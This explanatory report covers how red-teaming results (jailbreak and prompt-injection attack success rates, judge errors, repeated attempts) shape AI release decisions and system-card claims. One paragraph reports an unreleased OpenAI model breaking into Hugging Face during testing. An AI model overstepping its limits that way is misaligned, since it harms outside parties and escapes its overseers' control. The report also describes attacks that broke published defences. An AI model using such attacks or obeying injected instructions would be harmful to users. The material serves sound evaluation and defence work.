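# From Adversarial Test Results to AI Release Decisions and Public Safety Claims

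## What adversarial tests measure and where they enter a release decision

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means deliberately trying to get an AI model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as helping to make a biological weapon or leaking a user's files. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, a government institute, or members of the public who earn a reward for each flaw they report. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a model. When they release it, they also publish a system card (sometimes called a model card) that describes the tests, the safeguards and the company's judgement of the risks.

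A model may refuse nearly every harmful request from ordinary users and still comply after an expert works on it for a week. The developer has to use both facts to decide about release and to write a few sentences that the public can rely on. This requires deciding how much weight to give the expert's success. Probably very few models could ever be released if one such success were enough to block them, but a developer that ignored it would have checked its safeguards only against people who weren't trying to get past them.

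### The steps of a release decision

Large developers follow their own written policies when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of the steps. It covers three areas in which OpenAI thinks a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them even during development.

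OpenAI's process starts with automated capability tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or red teaming by experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard meant to block each one, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with a board committee overseeing it. For major releases, the company publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning, though it may redact or summarise some parts.

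The group must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a judgement that cannot be settled by any single test score. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Its rule concerns residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place. The company considers the scale and probability of harm. If the residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, which is also a matter of judgement, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

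Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses the risk that remains for each threat after its safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. One difference is that Anthropic publishes its overall argument about risk in a Risk Report every three to six months, separate from the system card released with each model. A significantly more capable model requires its own risk analysis between reports.

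These policies change often. Anthropic's is on its ninth version since 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in the framework.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test shows what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined adversary could extract. A safeguard test shows how hard it is to reach the same abilities through the product people use. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and restricting access. Many products also have classifiers, which are separate automated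 systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers.

Capability results and safeguard results are easy to confuse. A high capability score does not mean that the product will help a terrorist, since its safeguards may prevent that. Breaking a safeguard matters little if the underlying model has no dangerous capabilities, and for years developers could rely on this. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, developers can no longer make that argument and have to base the case for release on the safeguards, so adversarial tests now carry much more weight.

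OpenAI publicly moved from one argument to the other with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

Capability tests determine which safeguards apply, so a mistake in them carries over into the steps that follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

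*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers then list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and judge whether the safeguards are enough when taken together. An adversarial result means very little unless the attacker is named, because "withstood attack" could refer to a casual amateur or a funded team.

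### Ordinary use, attack and the worst case

A typical-case result measures how often a model fails on ordinary or plainly harmful requests when nobody is trying to defeat its safeguards. An adversarial result measures how the model or its safeguards perform when someone is trying to defeat them. The worst-case result is the most damaging failure that any tester obtained. Despite its name, it is only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could obtain, because a better tester might have found a worse failure.

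Two common attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards against misuse by its user. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it.

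In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compared the typical-case and adversarial performance of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested each model on 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the change varied widely between models. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those larger models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the reworked prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

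The 18.65% figure is an average over eleven attacks, not a worst case. A real attacker would use whichever one worked best. The attacks were also fixed in advance and sent as single messages. Attackers who adapt to the system's responses generally do better.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

The usual measure of an adversarial test is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

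Twenty successes in 1,000 attempts give an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, but both numbers depend on how a study counts. Some studies count each attempt separately, while others count each harmful request once and score it as a success if any of several attempts worked.

Another AI model then usually judges which answers are successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for eight attacks on three models under three judging procedures. The mean ASR for the same attacks is 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on the procedure. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that an attack's ASR can drop sharply if researchers require ten successes on a prompt instead of one, because some single successes are flukes.

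A judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models appear different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to err towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other.

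Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

Probability of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 100 will succeed about 63% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model resists 99% of attacks, even though someone who tried 100 times would probably get through.

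Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect behind a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 sampled answers per request and succeeded if the best of them worked, while the second got only one answer. At a 1% success rate per answer, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Meta model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests, compared with 31% for single tries in an earlier study. Many of the requests were fairly harmless, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger, but the increase shows how much repeated tries alone can raise the success rate.

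The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same, which is rarely true of real attempts. Suppose the average is 1% because one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. Then 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request have a 1% chance of at least one success, while the formula gives 63%. The formula can also underestimate the success of attackers who learn from each failure, since their chances rise as they go. A developer that bans accounts after a few suspicious prompts may cut the series short. A measured success rate within k attempts, which some system cards now include, is therefore more useful than a calculated one.

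If every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. For n independent attacks that all fail, the upper limit on that rate at the conventional 95% confidence level is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 300 failed attacks the rate could be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 as high as 0.1%.

If the rate is at that upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same equation. A clean record is therefore reassuring mainly about attackers who make far fewer attempts than the testers did. It also covers only attackers like the ones in the sample, so three thousand failures with last year's jailbreaks are no evidence about a technique that someone invents next month.

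An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Testers attack two models in ten scenarios, and attempts within each scenario are independent. Model A fails 1% of the time in nine scenarios and 11% of the time in the tenth. Model B fails 6% of the time in five scenarios and never in the other five.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR per attempt | 2% | 3% |
| ASR in the worst scenario | 11% | 6% |
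| Success within 10 attempts, mean over scenarios | 15% | 23% |
| Success within 100 attempts, mean over scenarios | 67% | 50% |

Model A is safer on average and against an attacker who makes ten attempts, while Model B is safer in its worst scenario and against an attacker who makes 100. All of these figures are correct, so a company could make either model look safer by choosing which ones to report. But the choice of model hardly matters against an attacker who makes 100 attempts and knows which scenario is weakest, because that attacker succeeds against both more than 99% of the time.

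### What a failure proves

Red teaming often serves as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a month without one shows only that these testers, with their skills and budget, did not find a hole in that time. Capability tests have the same limitation, and OpenAI's framework accounts for it by treating any one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound. The amount of effort behind a failed search does indicate how hard a hole is to find, which is the idea behind measuring safeguards in hours of expert work, but it cannot prove that no hole exists.

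Proving that a weakness exists does not show how often people will exploit it or what they gain if they do. Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity, and an ASR alone measures neither. Likelihood depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed. A model that fails on one in a million harmful requests will fail about ten times a day if it receives ten million of them daily. If it fails one time in 20 on a request that only two people make in a year, it will most likely go years without failing. The rate can also rise overnight for everyone if somebody posts a universal jailbreak online.

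Severity depends largely on uplift, which is what the model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available. Instructions available in any library add almost nothing, however easily the model gives them out. The UK institute, in a document from when it was called the AI Safety Institute, describes studies that measure uplift by comparing what bad actors can do with an AI system to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. OpenAI's biology threshold instead uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so a new model's uplift doesn't shrink each time a competitor releases something similar, as it would if measured against today's tools. OpenAI may still relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective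 than the other company.

### Over-claiming and under-claiming

When a developer turns such results into a public statement, it can over-claim by saying that a system is safer than the evidence supports, or under-claim by saying that it is less safe. It would over-claim if it quoted a typical-case refusal rate as a measure of resistance to attack, or wrote that a model has no universal jailbreak when testers merely failed to find one. Examples of under-claiming are treating one narrow jailbreak as the collapse of all the system's safeguards and describing the abilities of the unguarded test version as if any customer could reach them. Over-claiming exposes people to risks they did not know about, while under-claiming can keep a useful model from people who would have benefited. If under-claiming happens often, readers may also stop taking the warnings seriously.

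A developer can be cautious in its release decision without under-claiming. OpenAI's governance framework describes treating some models as having crossed a capability threshold because the company could not rule it out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had. If the company reports exactly that in the system card, the claim matches the evidence, however strict the safeguards are.

A failure found after release, such as a new jailbreak, does not by itself show that the developer over-claimed. That depends on what the card said. The discovery of a universal jailbreak disproves a claim that the model was robust to them, but not a claim that a named group of testers had searched for a stated number of hours and found none.

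## Published attack success rates that misled: retested defences and model rankings

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had found ASRs close to zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and got ASRs above 90% for most of them.

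### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The 12 defences were of four types. Prompting defences add instructions, for example by marking which text the model should trust or by repeating the user's request after any outside material. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filtering defences run a separate classifier on the model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

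For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. One kind used the model's internal workings to calculate changes to a prompt. Another was an AI model that learned from its own results over 32 sessions of five tries for each target. A third was an automated search that revised its earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries. More than 500 people also entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power, and gave some a description of the defence, because they wanted to learn whether anyone could break each defence, not what resources that would take.

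Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages and travel bookings and may come across malicious instructions. The table gives results for two models with and without some of the defences. The static columns show how often AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded, and the search columns show how often the automated search did.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
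|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filtering) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filtering) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini had a static ASR of 0% with no added defence, so the zeros below it are not evidence that the defences work. Every GPT-5 Mini row in the table would have met a release threshold of "below 5% on the standard attack", including the row for the undefended model, which the search broke in 75% of scenarios.

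Defences based on training did no better. MetaSecAlign's attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the rate for Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, rose to 100%. These rates don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test procedure, and the procedures differed.

Some defences made attacks harder. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few customers would accept.

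On the 29 scenarios that both the human attackers and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a large group of people with a single automated run, though, and the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios reached 75%. The success rate per submission was far lower. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A developer could truthfully report either that MELON stopped nearly every attempt on that task or that someone still got through, and the two reports would give readers opposite impressions.

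Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside material, because their attacks would have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences restrict what an agent can do, but their omission means that "12 out of 12" does not prove that every kind of defence fails.

### Why the original figures were so low

Most of the original evaluations reused fixed collections of attacks that had worked on earlier models. Some designers had also trained or tuned their defences on similar examples, and a defence can learn to recognise those without learning to stop new attacks. Other evaluations used automated attacks from earlier research, but ran them with little computing power and didn't adapt them to the defence.

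Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers spend time attacking their own defences by hand, since the designer often knows best where the weaknesses are.

Papers that propose new attacks can mislead in the other direction. While building their benchmark, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the ASRs that some attack papers had reported. One reason is that researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request. Newer models may also resist attacks that worked on older ones. Researchers benefit from publishing rates that make their own attack or defence look effective, so those rates probably deserve the most scepticism.

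### One number per model

Rankings of models have similar problems. On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took 50 random requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. Cisco's headline result was a "100% attack success rate", which it said meant that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt".

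Cisco defined ASR as the share of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak. R1 may therefore have refused many attempts before one worked, and Cisco did not report how many. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts and that R1 "failed every single test". This described 50 searches as 50 single attempts, which would be a much worse result for R1.

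OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest ASR, at 26%. SecurityWeek reported that the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave the 96% figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On 50 requests, 96% is 48 successes, so R1 and Llama differed by two requests, which could easily be chance.

The whole assessment cost less than $50, so it is good evidence that R1 had little resistance to cheap automated attacks and that o1-preview had much more. It is poor evidence that R1 was uniquely unsafe. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have compromised the model's safety, but the test can't show this because it did not compare training methods. Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells a security product called AI Defense and recommended in its post that businesses buy third-party safeguards,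 but that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

Cisco's next test of this kind on closed models, whose weights are not public, was much larger. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 of them, counting two settings of one model separately. Each received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to a refusal and try again. Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%.

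| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Model rankings differed considerably between single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite ranked twelfth of 15 on single prompts and first on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on multi-turn attacks. A customer who relied on the single-prompt results could easily have chosen the wrong model for a product that holds long conversations.

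When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A statement about the model's safety therefore means little unless it specifies whether reasoning was on.

Smaller differences in the ranking deserve less attention. With about 466 attacks per model, an ASR near 12% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus three percentage points. Six models had multi-turn ASRs between 11% and 14%, so the study can't rank them against each other. The true margins are probably wider, since each conversation included several attacks, which may not be independent.

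According to the study's subtitle, frontier closed models "collapse under iterative pressure". That fits Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, but the median multi-turn attack success rate was 16.20%, and all three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. In its summary, Cisco argued that companies need safeguards outside the model and named AI Defense as a product that the findings inform. Conley and Chang are more careful, noting that they tested models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product and chose some prompts for their high success rates. Their percentages therefore don't estimate how often real users or attackers get harmful answers.

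Conley and Chang also propose a rule for release decisions that calls for reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. In their own data, this rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR of all, and passes Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn ASR was twice as high. A model with an 80% ASR on both tests would also pass. The gap may be a useful reason to investigate further, but it is a poor measure of danger.

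### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a tester needs to know what two ASRs measure before comparing them. An ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, what resources and information they can use, and how the testers combine repeated tries into one result.

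A comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to medicine, where nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. Including more patients would reduce the random error in each rate, but the comparison would still be wrong.

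Conley and Chang's comparisons between models mostly meet the first condition, because every model faced the same prompts or the same attack procedure. Their comparison between single-turn and multi-turn rates doesn't meet it. An attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one, so extra turns can't make the best available attack weaker. Nova 2 Lite's drop from 34.05% single-turn to 7.89% multi-turn therefore probably comes from differences in the requests and techniques. Those differences may also explain part of GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68%.

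The choice of requests can distort an attack success rate even when every model gets the same ones, because a high rate on requests that aren't clearly harmful may only mean that the model is helpful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, in which models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. One request asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence, and answering it wouldn't violate any reasonable reading of the developers' policies. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly wouldn't violate it.

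### Errors by automated judges

Even with good requests, an automated judge's mistakes can distort the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability of success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

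In their example of two equally vulnerable systems, α is 0.5. Their figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, so the expected ASR is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%. On the other system, the TPR is 76% and the FPR is 16%, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. The judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems, so reporting it is not enough. Testers would need to check the judge's errors separately for each model and type of attack.

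False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of attacks on a well-defended model succeed, and that the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. The expected measured attack success rate is about 5.9%, and most of that is judge error. A developer that published this figure would understate the model's robustness.

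Real judges can be much worse than this. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%, by the paper's counts. (The text swaps the percentages, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) Attacks that make thousands of attempts are especially prone to this problem, because one attempt may eventually produce a harmless answer that the judge flags as harmful.

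Four other judges, tested on the same kind of material, were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. This result covers difficult answers that one judge had already flagged and leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, so it does not show that a judge's verdicts on a whole benchmark are close to random.

The paper suggests multiplying an attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which is the share of the successes it reports that are real. A reported ASR of 80% with a precision of 50% would become 40%. This corrects for false successes but not for real ones that the judge missed.

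Some of these errors may change success rates without changing rankings much. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) varied a setting that controls how random a judge's verdicts are. When ten harmful verdicts in a row were required, changing this setting alone moved one attack's ASR from 86% to 32%, but the order of the attacks mostly stayed the same. This is some reason to trust comparisons within a study more than the absolute rates, provided that the judge treats all models and attacks the same way.

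### The same requests with and without an attack

The benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, answers several of these objections. Maple and colleagues apply the same judge and the same definition of an unsafe answer to each request with and without a jailbreak, and then calculate a "Resilience Gap":

Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate as written − safe-answer rate under attack

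The average gap was 7.57 percentage points, but it varied by type of request. Requests about violent crime got unsafe answers 1.56% of the time as written and 16.67% under attack, so jailbreaks account for nearly all of the unsafe answers in that category. For sexual content, the rate was slightly higher without jailbreaks (20.31%) than with them (17.67%). A benchmark that reported only the rates under attack would make the two categories look almost equally vulnerable to jailbreaks.

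The benchmark also defines attack success more clearly than many earlier studies. The judge scores whether an answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and, separately, whether it gives practical help. For most categories, an answer counts as unsafe if it gets the highest score on either question. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

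Judge error remains a serious problem. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, the judge would flag 37.9% of a perfectly safe model's answers as unsafe. The measured average under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged safe answers less often across the whole benchmark, probably because many answers were plain refusals. Researchers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results.

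Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they withhold each model's results for individual hazards because they can't yet give proper margins of error. They do publish grades, most of which compare a model with a reference model. "Good" means that the model's unsafe-answer rate is between half and one and a half times the reference model's. A company that advertised this grade would be saying that its model is about as safe as the reference model, which may or may not be safe enough.

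Pairing does not fix the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found, because the attacks are still a fixed set. In the MLCommons test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to R1, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Yet when the research group FAR.AI tested the same model for *Security Stress Test*, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. The two tests used different requests, but the obvious explanation for the gap is that MLCommons reports an average over its attacks rather than the worst case.

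### Claims that each figure can support

| Figure | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Low ASR on a fixed set of attacks | These known attacks rarely work | The system resists determined attackers |
| High ASR from adaptive attackers | Attackers with this access and budget can break the system | Most attempts by ordinary attackers will succeed |
| Low ASR from adaptive attackers | Attackers of this kind usually failed within this budget | No attack works |
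| Ranking by a single ASR | One model failed more often than another on this test, if the difference exceeds the margin of error | One product is more dangerous than another |
| Resilience Gap | These jailbreaks changed the unsafe-answer rate by this much | New jailbreaks would have a similar effect |

Whenever a company publishes an attack success rate, including in the prompt-injection tables of its system cards, it should also report the attacker, the number of tries, the model's settings and the judge's error rate. For PIGuard, "An automated attacker with 800 queries succeeded in 71% of our test scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro" is accurate and useful to customers, while "Blocks prompt injections" would be an overclaim.

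Fixed attack sets are still useful in release decisions. They are easy to rerun, so they can show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. A model that fails against well-known attacks probably isn't ready for release if the resulting harm would be serious. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is ready, since the undefended GPT-5 Mini also passed.

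## Prompt-injection results in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had succeeded in 0.56% of its prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the rate for Opus 5 in coding at 90.93%. The figures don't conflict, because the test conditions had changed. Gray Swan, the security company that makes the attacker, had trained a stronger version, and Anthropic had changed which safeguards were running.

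Anthropic at least publishes enough detail for readers to see this. VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and found that OpenAI did not separate its results by type of task or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates.

### One attempt and 200 attempts

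Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 reports tests using Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its attacks based on what has worked. Shade never succeeded in coding tasks. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and with 200 attempts Shade succeeded at least once on 78.6% of its goals. These figures are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons before acting, and without additional safeguards.

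The success rate reaches only 78.6% within 200 attempts because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. Later cards report 14 computer-use scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so three scenarios apparently withstood all 200 attempts. Attempts on the other 11 must then have succeeded about 23% of the time on average.

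The safeguards cut the single-attempt attack success rate almost in half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but they cut the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%, or from 11 scenarios to eight. Customers facing a persistent attacker would therefore get less protection than the single-attempt figures suggest.

Single-attempt rates can also hide differences between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, includes results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview all had an attack success rate of 0.1% on one attempt. Within 100 attempts, the rate was 9.6% for Opus 4.8, 4.8% for Mythos 5 and 6.1% for Mythos Preview.

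### Attempts and scenarios

Starting in June, Anthropic reported its Shade results as two rates. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows both rates for the two main models in the June card, with extended thinking on. Each scenario had 200 attempts in the coding and computer-use tests and ten in the browser test.

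| Test | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Mythos 5, no added safeguards | Mythos 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.46%, 3 of 14 |
| Browser, safeguards then in use | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.5%, 5 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 6.5%, 25 of 129 |
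| Browser, updated safeguards | | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, safeguards lowered Mythos 5's attempt-level rate, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. Anthropic explains that the extra scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. It reports a p-value of about 0.45, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time. Chance is a reasonable explanation because a scenario with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 63% chance of breaking at least once in 200 independent attempts, so it could easily break in one run and hold in the next.

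Anthropic writes that safeguards "further reduced" the attempt-level rate for Mythos 5 in coding and treats the rise in broken scenarios as noise, but both changes are probably noise. The rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, which is a drop from 36 successes to about 33 in 8,000 attempts (40 scenarios with 200 attempts each). The test provides almost no evidence that these safeguards helped Mythos 5 in coding, although they clearly helped Opus 4.8.

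Which rate is more useful depends on the attack. An attacker who hides one instruction on a popular web page gets a single attempt at each of many agents, so the attempt-level rate applies. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.41% obeyed, the attacker would control 41. The scenario-level rate matters more when someone keeps attacking a single target. For Mythos 5 with safeguards, that rate was 27.5%.

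The browser results don't fit Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as "our most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. With the browser safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded in 25 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 but only five against Opus 4.8, another generally available model. Fable 5's classifiers might have blocked some of these attacks, but Anthropic did not test that. The claim fits the coding and computer-use results but overstates the model's robustness for people who use it in a browser.

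### No successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic responded to the browser result by building the updated safeguards, and no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded with them in place. The upper limit on the success rate depends on whether one counts scenarios or attempts. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/129, so up to 2.3% of similar scenarios might still break within ten attempts. Counting up to 1,290 separate attempts instead gives a limit of about 0.23% per attempt.

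These limits are consistent if attempts are independent, because ten attempts at 0.23% each give about a 2.3% chance of at least one success. They are inconsistent if attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten attempts always have the same result, the test contains only 129 independent observations, and the limit per attempt is also 2.3%.

The results without safeguards suggest that successful attempts cluster in certain scenarios. At a success rate of 29.7% per attempt, independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 97% of scenarios, but they did so in only 55%. The upper limit of 0.23% per attempt, which assumes independence, is therefore too low, and 2.3% of scenarios is the safer figure to quote.

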